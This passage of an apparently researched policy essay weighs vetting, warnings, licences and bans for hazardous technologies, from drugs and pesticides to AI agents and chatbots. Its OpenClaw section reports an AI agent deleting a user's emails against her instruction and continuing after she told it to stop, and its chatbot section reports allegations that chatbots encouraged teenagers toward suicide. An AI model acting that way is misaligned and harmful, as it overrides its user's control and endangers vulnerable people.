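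### Adding accidents

The model so far includes only deliberate harm. Suppose that one legitimate applicant in 100 is an uninformed user and that, with access, these 10,000 people would each cause an average of $5,000 in accidental harm to others. A competence test that turned away 80 per cent of them would prevent $40 million of harm. If the vetting were otherwise unchanged, it would be worthwhile once dH exceeded $8.9 million.

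A criminal record check would help much less. If it turned away 10 per cent of uninformed users, the same rate as for other legitimate applicants, it would prevent $5 million of accidental harm, and the threshold would be $12.8 million.

Preventing accidents could justify vetting even if no applicants were malicious. In this example, a competence test would be worthwhile if uninformed users did more than $15,000 of harm each on average. But a warning might prevent many of the same accidents for a few cents per person, without turning anyone away. Vetting should therefore have to outperform both a warning and open release.

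A freely available substitute also matters less when the harm is accidental. A fraudster who already has one good chatbot gains little from a second, but the second may give bad medical advice to people who never used the first. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that accident risks of this kind are likely to grow with the number of users.

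### When one misuse would be a catastrophe

If a successful misuse would kill a million people, and we value each life at $10 million, which is close to the figures US regulators use, the harm H is $10 trillion. Vetting is then worthwhile if access raises a malicious applicant's chance of success by slightly more than one in a million.

No trial could detect such a small effect, so the decision would depend on a guess. The same calculation could also justify too many restrictions, such as background checks for chemistry students. A very large H is a good reason to investigate a risk carefully, but it doesn't show that a particular technology makes the catastrophe more likely.

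On the other hand, vetting might not be strict enough, since in the example it still admits one malicious applicant. Withholding the technology from everybody would stop him too, but would lose about $880 million, which is the benefit to the 900,000 approved users minus the cost of the checks. So open release is best when dH is below $13.3 million, vetting is best between $13.3 million and $880 million, and withholding is best above that. For the misuse that kills a million people, withholding is best once access raises its probability by about 1 in 11,000.

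### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some technologies might be impossible to withhold. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to make an atomic bomb from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would work it out. It could ban glass, but pieces would still be lying around for decades.

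Most people would never use such a bomb, but Bostrom's argument depends on a small group he calls the apocalyptic residual, who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If even a few hundred of them each destroyed a city, civilisation might not recover.

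Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

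A technology that is fairly hard to use can still create this kind of vulnerability if a single use does enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, the result would be catastrophic even if only one team ever succeeded.

This also explains why reducing the number of dangerous people might not help much. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then lower the chance of disaster by only about five percentage points. Vetting that stopped 90 per cent of them would lower it by about 17 points. That is valuable, but most of the danger would remain if the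 chance was high to begin with.

Vetting could prevent more harm while a technology is new. If only a few laboratories can use it, screening their staff may keep it away from dangerous people for several years and give others time to build defences. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This is much like hosted access to an AI model.

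Nick Bostrom thinks any general solution to a danger made from common materials would have to include extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by AI. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world economy. He acknowledges that it could help a dictator stay in power, and does not conclude that governments should build it. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss how conditional Bostrom's argument is.

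In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, where nobody can see the dangerous one until it is out. He thinks researchers could map in advance how technologies depend on one another, so that society could avoid specific dangerous branches. Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, since totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise some of its members, and that resisting totalitarianism would shrink it.

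The size of the residual, meaning the individuals who would destroy a city on their own, is also uncertain. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the motive exists. But two organisations are weak evidence of how many such individuals there are. The case for very intrusive policing depends on his figure of one in a million, which rests mainly on the diversity of human motives.

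### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding a technology works only if everyone who could release it holds back. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one, a landowner called Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

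The unilateralist's curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. Each person estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too high. If anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Auctions have a similar problem. The winner may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

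Suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, and that each of n developers independently has a probability q of wrongly deciding to release it. The probability that they all hold back is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly releasing a technology, the chance that at least one releases it is 5 per cent with one developer, 23 per cent with five and 64 per cent with twenty. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent with twenty developers, each would have to make the mistake only about once in 400 decisions.

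The curse is more serious for open-weight releases than for hosted access, which a developer can end once it realises its mistake.

The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they often rely on the same tests and read the same research. If a shared test misses a danger, they may all be wrong. If all twenty developers always made the same decision, the chance of a wrong release would be 5 per cent, the same as with one developer.

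Competition can work in the other direction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. This would raise q itself. Williams and colleagues also warn that one company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to do the same at the same time. The formula gives the chance of at least one release, but not the number of companies that might follow.

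Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or agree to follow a majority vote. Biologists did something similar in 1974. They paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following year.

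One objection to the principle proposed by Bostrom and colleagues is that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it means the principle should apply mainly to actions that could do severe and irreversible harm.

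Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of twenty developers independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, at least one would block it 64 per cent of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake very unlikely, as long as the developers didn't all rely on the same faulty test.

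## Does informing users make a hazardous technology safe?

A warning can replace a restriction only if people understand the warning and act on it. American drug regulation is a good source of evidence on this, because a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter may first have to test whether ordinary customers do both.

### How drug companies test their customers

*Potential Effects of Introducing Behind the Counter Drugs* (Sood, Sun and colleagues, 2008) lists four conditions for the open sale of a drug in the United States. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, and it must have little potential for misuse and abuse. Customers must be able to understand the label and diagnose themselves, and to use the drug safely and effectively without a health professional. Companies can test the last two with three kinds of study.

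In a label comprehension study, people read the proposed label and answer questions about imaginary customers. One example in FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) is Sally, who is pregnant and wants to take Drug X. Participants decide whether she may take it and then explain why, since they have a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly. FDA wants these studies to include people who read poorly, and recommends writing the label so that a ten-year-old could follow it.

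The company sets a pass mark in advance for each of the most important messages. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences between samples, must be above that mark. FDA cautions that even a good result doesn't predict what customers will do with the drug.

A self-selection study asks participants about themselves. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) suggests starting with "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" This question is harder than the one about Sally, because participants have to know their own medical history. A man may understand that diabetics should avoid a drug and still take it because he doesn't know he has diabetes.

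Actual-use studies help the FDA learn how consumers will use a drug in practice. People can buy the drug and take it home, and researchers follow what they do.

### Lovastatin's three rejections

Merck tried three times to get lovastatin sold without a prescription. Lovastatin is a statin, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol and with it the risk of a heart attack. Many people who would benefit from a statin don't take one, and Merck argued that over-the-counter sales would reach them.

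Gottlieb (2000), in *FDA says statin cannot be sold over the counter*, reported the first failed attempt to get a statin approved for sale without a prescription. An advisory panel said there was no evidence that consumers could use a 10 mg dose safely and effectively without a doctor.

Merck then proposed selling 20 mg lovastatin over the counter to men aged 45 and over and women aged 55 and over who had moderately high LDL and two other risk factors. In CUSTOM, an actual-use study, researchers offered the drug for sale to 3,316 people in shopping malls, and 1,061 bought it. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* reports the FDA reviewer's finding that a third of users did not know their LDL level at the first visit, 43 per cent had fewer than two of the risk factors, and 55 per cent had at least one of the label's reasons for caution. Nearly 38 per cent of the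 women were under 55, and some were young enough to become pregnant, although the label told pregnant women not to take the drug.

Estimates of how many people chose correctly differ widely. Sood and colleagues cite published papers on CUSTOM in which 66 per cent of buyers were eligible. But Wolfe reports in *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* that FDA's review found only 14 per cent of participants initially chose correctly by the label without a doctor's intervention. At least part of the gap exists because many participants had asked a doctor, which probably improved their choices but did not show that the label was enough.

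In January 2005 the panel voted 20 to 3 against open sale. Its members agreed that the dose was effective and that people could take it without liver tests, but they had doubts about the customers. Several who voted no would have accepted sale by a pharmacist who first talked to the customer, as Britain had recently allowed for another statin.

Merck rewrote the label and ran a self-selection study, SELECT, with more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop. About 72 per cent judged correctly whether the drug was right for them, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. A Merck spokesperson called the company's results "overwhelmingly favorable", but Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the sale, cited the FDA's finding that 75 per cent of those who decided on their own to buy the drug were unsuitable for it.

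Both figures can be right. In one arm of the study, with 662 participants, 439 correctly refused the drug and 34 correctly chose it. If 75 per cent of the buyers in this arm were unsuitable, which was the average across the whole study, then 102 unsuitable people would have chosen the drug alongside the 34 suitable ones, and 87 people would have turned down a drug that suited them.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
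|---|---|---|
| How many of all participants decided correctly? | 473 of 662 | 71% |
| How many of those who chose the drug were suitable? | 34 of 136 | 25% |
| How many of those who should have refused it did so? | 439 of 541 | 81% |
| How many of those who were suitable chose it? | 34 of 121 | 28% |

On these estimates, 82 per cent of participants would have been right if everyone had refused the drug, a higher share than were right using the label. The headline figure was high mainly because most participants were unsuitable for the drug. FDA's guidance tells companies to pick the measure that fits the main danger, so for a drug that could kill diabetics, the third row would matter most.

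Wolfe reports that 21.5 per cent of those who chose to buy had too low a risk of heart disease for any proven benefit, a mistake that was not dangerous. More worryingly, about 30 per cent of people who had diabetes or had already had a heart attack or stroke wanted to buy. Half of those in this group who already took a cholesterol drug said they would switch to lovastatin, which would have been a weaker treatment for most of them.

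But the drug might also have helped people whom no doctor was treating. Sood and colleagues cite a model in which ten years of use prevented up to 33,100 heart-disease events per million users, or 23,300 after allowing for people who gave up a stronger drug. So a label that many people misapplied might still have done more good than harm. However, the model was based on users in CUSTOM, many of whom had a doctor's advice.

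The panel voted 10 to 2, with one abstention, against selling Mevacor over the counter. The FDA also rejected the switch, because patients could not judge whether the drug was right for them, according to Pink Sheet's *Mevacor Daily OTC Switch Rejected Based On Patient Inability To Self Select*.

### A questionnaire in place of a doctor

In December 2024 FDA issued a rule for drugs that customers can't choose or use safely from the label alone. *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets a company sell such a drug without a prescription if customers first complete an extra step, such as a screening questionnaire. The company must report to FDA any failure of the extra step. FDA's main estimate is that customers would save about $34 per purchase in time, travel and fees. The rule took effect in May 2025, according to Hayes (2025) in *Convergence*.

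The best evidence for the idea comes from another statin, rosuvastatin. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) describes a trial in which 1,196 people entered their cholesterol, blood pressure and current medicines into a web application. Each person received one of three results: do not use the drug, ask a doctor, or go ahead. The result matched a clinician's assessment 90.7 per cent of the time. The people who took the drug for six months lowered their LDL cholesterol by an average of 35.5 per cent.

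This is a large improvement on lovastatin's label, but the trial's conditions were easier than those in a real shop. Only 4.1 per cent of participants had limited literacy, and a clinician went over the results with everyone who continued to treatment, which would not happen to a customer at home. AstraZeneca's record of the trial, *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, lists a single group, so nobody used an ordinary label for comparison.

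A questionnaire also depends on honest answers. If it rejects a woman as too young, she can retake it and add five years to her age. Few people have much reason to lie to get a cholesterol drug, and those who do mostly endanger themselves. A questionnaire would be a poor safeguard for explosives, because a buyer who plans to hurt others has good reason to lie.

By late July 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug under the rule. There is political pressure to go further. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in February 2026 that "everything should be over the counter" unless a drug is unsafe, addictive or needs monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to drop 2-study requirement, eyes broader OTC access*. Lovastatin would have been hard to classify by that test, because the panel thought customers were making unsafe choices about pills that were themselves safe.

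### Teaching new drivers and limiting them

Choosing a drug is one decision, whereas driving requires thousands of small ones, many made in less than a second. Societies have tried both teaching new drivers about the danger and keeping them out of the most dangerous situations.

Teaching users has a disappointing record. Roberts and Kwan (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, reviewed three randomised trials with almost 18,000 students and found no evidence that the courses reduced crashes. The courses helped teenagers get their licences earlier, so any gain in skill had to make up for the extra driving.

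*Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker and colleagues, 2003) combined randomised trials, mostly in the United States, of letters, classes and individual sessions for licensed drivers. Drivers who received the education had 2 per cent fewer crashes, with a confidence interval from 4 per cent fewer to 1 per cent more. They also committed 4 per cent fewer traffic offences. The trials included about 300,000 drivers, enough to detect a large benefit.

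Under graduated licensing, a learner first drives with an adult in the car, then alone but with limits, such as no driving late at night or with a car full of friends, and later gets a full licence. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*. In the studies that adjusted for other trends, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of about 15 per cent in the first year, and crashes with injuries by about 21 per cent.

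The studies of graduated licensing are weaker in design than the trials of driver education. Governments introduced it for everybody at once, so researchers had to compare crash rates before and after, or between places with different rules. Still, the effects were much larger than those of driver education, and stricter schemes tended to reduce crashes more.

Graduated licensing may delay some fatal crashes rather than prevent them. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared US states from 1986 to 2007. Strong schemes were associated with a 26 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but a 12 per cent higher rate among 18-year-olds. One possible reason is that many teenagers waited until 18, when the limits often no longer applied, and then started driving alone with little practice. If so,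 a restriction works best when it also gives people a safe way to gain experience.

### Safety caps and careless parents

A physical barrier can change how careful people are, even if it seems not to depend on their understanding the hazard. In 1972 the FDA required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist Kip Viscusi found in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, and that the rate at which children swallowed painkillers in general rose after 1972.

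Viscusi's explanation is that parents took fewer precautions. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open. Others left bottles within reach because they thought the caps were childproof, and also became careless with medicines that had ordinary caps.

The economist Gregory Rodgers came to a different conclusion about deaths. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), he estimated that the caps had prevented about 460 deaths of young children between 1974 and 1992, a reduction of up to 45 per cent. In 2002 he found that they had reduced aspirin deaths by about a third. Rodgers worked for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency responsible for the rule, but his figures allow for long-term trends and changes in consumption of the drugs.

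The two economists measured different things. A stiff cap might not keep a child from getting at the pills, but it could slow him down enough that he swallows three instead of thirty. A simpler explanation for the rise in painkiller poisonings is that paracetamol was replacing aspirin in American homes, so there were more bottles of it for children to find. I think Rodgers has the better case on whether the caps were worth having, though Viscusi's mechanism is plausible, and caps don't protect children when parents leave them off.

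### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer and accounts. Users send it instructions through a messaging app. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it comes with dozens of skills, from sending email to controlling the lights at home, and users can install others from a public directory. It spread quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. By early February more than 100,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, but nobody knows how many of them ran it.

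A user can install OpenClaw with a single line of code. *Who is OpenClaw for?* argues that this makes it look suitable for non-technical people, when running it properly takes someone who is comfortable managing servers and willing to check other people's add-ons before installing them. *Before You Install OpenClaw Read This First* quotes one of the maintainers, who wrote in the project's chat group that OpenClaw is "far too dangerous" to use safely for anyone who can't understand how to run a command line.

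The warning was clear, but someone who followed the one-line instructions might never have visited the chat group where it was posted. The warning also left out what could go wrong, which users need to know to take precautions.

SecureMac's *Basic briefing the Clawdbot Moltbot OpenClaw fiasco* reports that copies of the software exposed to the internet had leaked passwords, private keys and messages, and that fake downloads and malicious plugins were spreading. Researchers at the technology company Cisco tested one add-on and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. These harms can also affect people who didn't take the risk, because a leaked inbox contains other people's messages.

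Better-informed users also had accidents. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. It then started deleting emails and kept going when she asked it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

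Yue knew far more about AI than the people the maintainer was warning, and she had first tested the program somewhere safe. The test succeeded because the fault appeared only with a large inbox, so it increased her confidence without reducing the risk.

A product change would have protected her better than another warning. The software around the model could block deletions until the user presses a button, regardless of what is still in the model's context. It could also give the model read-only access at first. This resembles graduated licensing, with the limits built into the software.

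### Chatbots and teenagers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the characters and that it had encouraged him to die. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, before any court had decided whether her allegations were true.

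Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent.

If OpenAI's count is right, it gives little reassurance that warnings work. Character.AI also displayed a notice in its chats that everything the characters said was made up. The notice was accurate and easy to understand, but a lonely teenager can know that a chatbot isn't a person and still want to talk to it all night. These cases can't show how often such messages work, since teenagers who took the advice and got help do not appear in lawsuits.

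Both companies have since added restrictions based on age. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began estimating whether users were minors from signs such as their patterns of use. Users it classes as under 18 get a more restricted ChatGPT, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. A California law that took effect the same month requires companion chatbots to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

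There is still little evidence about whether these measures protect teenagers. The closest comparison is with age checks on pornography. Lang and colleagues (2025) studied internet searches in US states that introduced these checks. Searches for the largest website that complied fell by 51 per cent. Searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48 per cent, and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by 24 per cent. The data don't separate minors from adults, so they can't show how many children the checks stopped. They suggest that many people will look for a way around a check if an alternative is easy to find.

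Age estimates are also rough. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that guesses age from a face, and even good systems were wrong by about three years on average. A 16-year-old could easily pass for 19. A company can catch more minors by demanding documents from everyone who looks under 25, but then many young adults have to hand over a passport to use a chatbot.

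Mill excluded children from his argument that people should judge risks to themselves, so an age limit is easier to defend in principle than most user-based restrictions. In practice, though, a teenager shut out of a supervised service may switch to something without safeguards, possibly an open-weight model on his own computer. Companies should track both how many users they turn away and where those users go.

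### A legal duty to teach

From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply AI systems or use them in their work to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* explains. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

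The European Commission later proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and the member states encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament refused, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the compromise, a weaker duty, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

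The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Companies should consider what these people already know, where they will use the system, and whom it will affect, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply. Lawmakers justified replacing the earlier, stricter rule partly by its cost to small firms.

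Requiring only an effort to train staff is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts. It is harder to defend for a hospital whose staff rely on an AI system to read scans, where one would want to know whether the training worked. If FDA had applied the same standard to lovastatin, Merck could have met it by showing that it had tried to write a good label.

The duty also does not cover many of the people discussed in this section. The AI Act calls an organisation or person using an AI system a deployer, but excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Article 4 therefore requires nobody to train a man who installs OpenClaw to sort his own email, or a teenager who talks to a chatbot at home.

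### When information is enough

Wolfe thought open sale worked well for painkillers and allergy medicines because people can feel the symptoms, tell quickly whether the drug is helping, and adjust the dose. High cholesterol has no symptoms, so a customer who makes a mistake with a statin gets no sign of it. The radiation from a shoe-shop X-ray machine was just as hard to notice.

Information is most useful for a hazard that people can recognise and easily avoid, such as mixing bleach with the wrong cleaner. When the right choice depends on facts about the user, a label tends to fail, but a questionnaire or a conversation can work much better. Sood and colleagues describe a survey of 403 Australians who bought asthma inhalers. Those without a prescription were 2.9 times as likely to undertreat their asthma, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for how often people saw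 a doctor, which suggests that talking to a doctor mattered more than having the label.

Informing users helps much less when safety takes practice, as in driving, or when a person understands the danger but finds it hard to stop. Limits on exposure help more in these cases, provided that people can't easily get around them. Explaining a danger also doesn't stop someone who wants to cause harm.

An AI agent may have faults that even its developer doesn't know about and so can't warn users about. The developer could still borrow the FDA's methods before offering the agent to the public. It could ask people whether they understand the warning, then ask whether the agent is suitable for them, and finally watch them use it for a few weeks. Yue's experience suggests that this last test should include people with very full inboxes.

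## Have licences, prescriptions and sales restrictions reduced harm?

When a warning is not enough, governments often restrict who may buy a technology. As with graduated licensing, researchers usually have to measure the effect by comparing places with and without the rule, or the same place before and after it. Either comparison can mislead, because places with strict rules differ from those with lax ones in other ways, and governments tend to act when a problem is already changing.

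Deaths and hospital admissions are common enough for researchers to study prescriptions, pesticides, handguns and the ingredients of methamphetamine statistically. Attacks with dangerous pathogens are too rare for that, but one criminal case is directly relevant to whether experts are safe users.

### Prescriptions

General prescription rules in the United States date from 1938, when a new law required drug companies to put adequate instructions on their labels. The FDA decided that labels could not make some drugs safe, so it allowed their sale only on prescription. Congress had passed the law after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed 105 people, according to the Cato Institute. A prescription did not protect against that mistake, since doctors had prescribed the medicine to some of the victims.

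The economist Sam Peltzman, whose work Flanigan used in her moral case against prescription laws, tested whether requiring prescriptions made people healthier. *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (Peltzman 1987) looks at American deaths over time and then at differences between countries. His shorter article, *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?*, points out that the US rate of accidental poisoning deaths fell by about two-thirds in the four decades before the requirement began in 1938, although people were taking more drugs. About a third of drug purchases were already on prescription. The death rate began to rise within a decade of the new rule, and by the mid-1970s it was more than twice as high as in 1938. Peltzman thinks the most likely cause was the arrival of powerful new drugs after the Second World War, so the American figures are weak evidence about the rule's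 effect.

The international comparison was more informative, because pharmacies in many countries ignored prescription laws. In Santiago, Peltzman saw prescription drugs displayed in shop windows as the sale item of the week. He compared nine middle-income countries and territories that enforced their laws in the 1970s, including Argentina and Spain, with thirteen that did not, including Chile and Greece.

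Deaths from infectious disease were four times as high where pharmacies ignored the law. But those countries were also poorer, and once Peltzman allowed for income and inequality, he found no statistically significant difference. Deaths from poisoning were about the same in both groups. Since richer countries would normally have fewer of them, he estimated that enforcing prescription laws raised poisoning deaths by 50 to 100 per cent. (The Cato Institute presents this figure as a finding about the United States, but it comes from the middle-income countries.)

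His explanation is that people who have to see a doctor get stronger drugs. Total drug consumption did not depend on enforcement, but enforcement seemed to raise consumption of prescription drugs by more than half. Without enforcement, many people apparently chose weaker remedies.

The result is interesting but fragile. Peltzman had only 22 places to compare, and he decided which of them enforced their laws by asking people who knew the local drug trade. The increase in poisonings appears only after adjusting for income. If richer countries simply kept better records of poisonings, the adjustment would make better records look like extra deaths. A sample of 22 could also easily miss a moderate benefit, and death rates leave out people who fell ill and recovered. Peltzman called the evidence "crude and tentative". He looked for a large health benefit and did not find one, but his evidence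 is too weak to show that prescription requirements cause poisonings.

Cotet and Benjamin (2013), in *Medical Regulation and Health Outcomes*, studied a narrower rule, under which some US states forbade doctors to prescribe for patients they had not physically examined. This made it harder to get drugs illegally, but also harder for doctors to treat patients remotely. They estimated that the rule raised deaths from disease by 1 per cent, or 8.5 per 100,000 people, and reduced deaths from injury, a category that includes drug overdoses, by 6.7 per cent, or 2.5 per 100,000. On these figures, the rule led to about six more deaths per 100,000 people overall. The effects were larger in rural areas and where doctors were scarce, as one would expect if the rule kept patients from getting treatment.

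States adopted the rule at different times, so Cotet and Benjamin could compare changes in death rates between states that had it and states that did not yet. The main difficulty, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains, is that states chose whether to adopt the rule, perhaps for reasons connected with their residents' health. Cotet and Benjamin matched similar counties to address this, but matching can account only for measured differences. A 1 per cent rise in all deaths from disease also seems large for a rule that affected only patients whose doctors would otherwise have treated them without an examination, so the direction of the two effects is more believable than their size.

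Neither study followed the drugs after they left the pharmacy. In the US government's 2019 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about half of the people who had misused prescription painkillers said they last got them from a friend or relative, and more than a third had a prescription from a doctor. So the prescription requirement failed both when drugs reached people they weren't prescribed for and when doctors prescribed them to people who misused them.

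### Pesticides

In the United States, the EPA classifies some of the most hazardous pesticides as "restricted use". Only a certified applicator, or in most cases someone working under one, may use them. Applicants must show they can handle the products safely, usually by passing an exam, and must renew their certification every few years. Dealers keep records of their buyers.

These licences mainly protect against accidents and pollution. For the weedkiller paraquat, the EPA also requires special training. The agency had counted 17 deaths since 2000 among people who accidentally swallowed paraquat, many after someone had poured it into a drinks bottle.

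But pesticides kill far more people through suicide. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* estimates that there are between 110,000 and 168,000 such deaths a year worldwide, and they are most common in poor farming communities. Licences are badly suited to preventing these deaths, because a farmer who passes a safety exam can still be at risk during a crisis, as can everyone else in his household. In South Asia, at least half of the people who die this way had not bought the pesticide shortly beforehand, so a check at the shop would have come too late.

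Gunnell and colleagues (2017) reviewed 27 studies from 16 countries, some of national bans and some of restrictions on sales. In five of the six countries with studies of bans, pesticide suicides fell afterwards, and in three of those five the total number of suicides fell too. Greece was the exception. *National or population level interventions addressing the social determinants of mental health* gives the size of the effect: where pesticides were a common method, bans brought pesticide suicides 24 to 40 per cent below the expected rate, and all suicides 8 to 24 per cent below it. (It also rates the quality of the review as critically low.)

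The results for sales restrictions were more mixed. Pesticide suicides fell in three of the five countries studied. In Denmark, one of the three, total suicides also fell, but so did suicides by other methods, which suggests that something besides the restrictions was reducing suicides. Gunnell and colleagues found no high-quality study of rules that limited sales to people who needed a pesticide for their work.

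This makes it hard to say how much better bans are than licences. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that governments mostly introduced licences between 1960 and 1975 and bans between 1984 and 2012, so comparing the two also means comparing different decades, countries and chemicals. According to *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, that review still concluded that bans were more effective. There is good reason to expect this, because a ban changes which chemicals people keep in their sheds, regardless of who they are.

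Newer studies strengthen the case for bans but don't settle how bans compare with licences, because nobody has produced a good new study of licences. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, found nine studies published since 2017, all from Asia. Pesticide suicides fell in all nine, and by between 28 and 60.5 per cent in the six that allowed for earlier trends. However, only one of the nine had a low risk of bias throughout, and a fall in pesticide suicides doesn't always mean a fall in total suicides. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48 per cent after a series of bans, while suicides overall rose by 3 per cent.

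South Korea is the most difficult example. In late 2011 the government began restricting paraquat and banned several other highly toxic pesticides, then banned paraquat completely a year later. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, followed the results to the end of 2023. Pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month to 81, but suicides by all methods averaged 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 after it.

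Kim and colleagues do not think that people switched methods, because the rise in another method began in 2008, three years before the ban, and among a different group of people. They estimate that the ban prevented about 10,800 pesticide suicides, with a confidence interval that runs from 29,715 prevented to 567 added. The ban may well have saved many lives while other causes offset the fall. But because total suicides stayed flat, the fall in pesticide suicides does not by itself show that fewer people died by suicide.

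A restriction can save lives even when people switch to another product. If people in a crisis turn to a less toxic one, more of them survive, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by 70 per cent over two decades of pesticide regulation, according to Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*. They then looked for the pesticides that were still killing people, so that the government could deal with those next. Farmers seem to have lost little, since Manuweera and colleagues (2008) found no drop in crop yields after the earlier Sri Lankan bans.

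Leaving pesticides on sale and asking households to be careful with them has worked less well. In a Sri Lankan trial covering about 53,000 households, giving villages lockable storage boxes did not significantly reduce pesticide poisoning. The University of Bristol's *Highly hazardous pesticides* concludes that governments should concentrate on bans.

### Handguns

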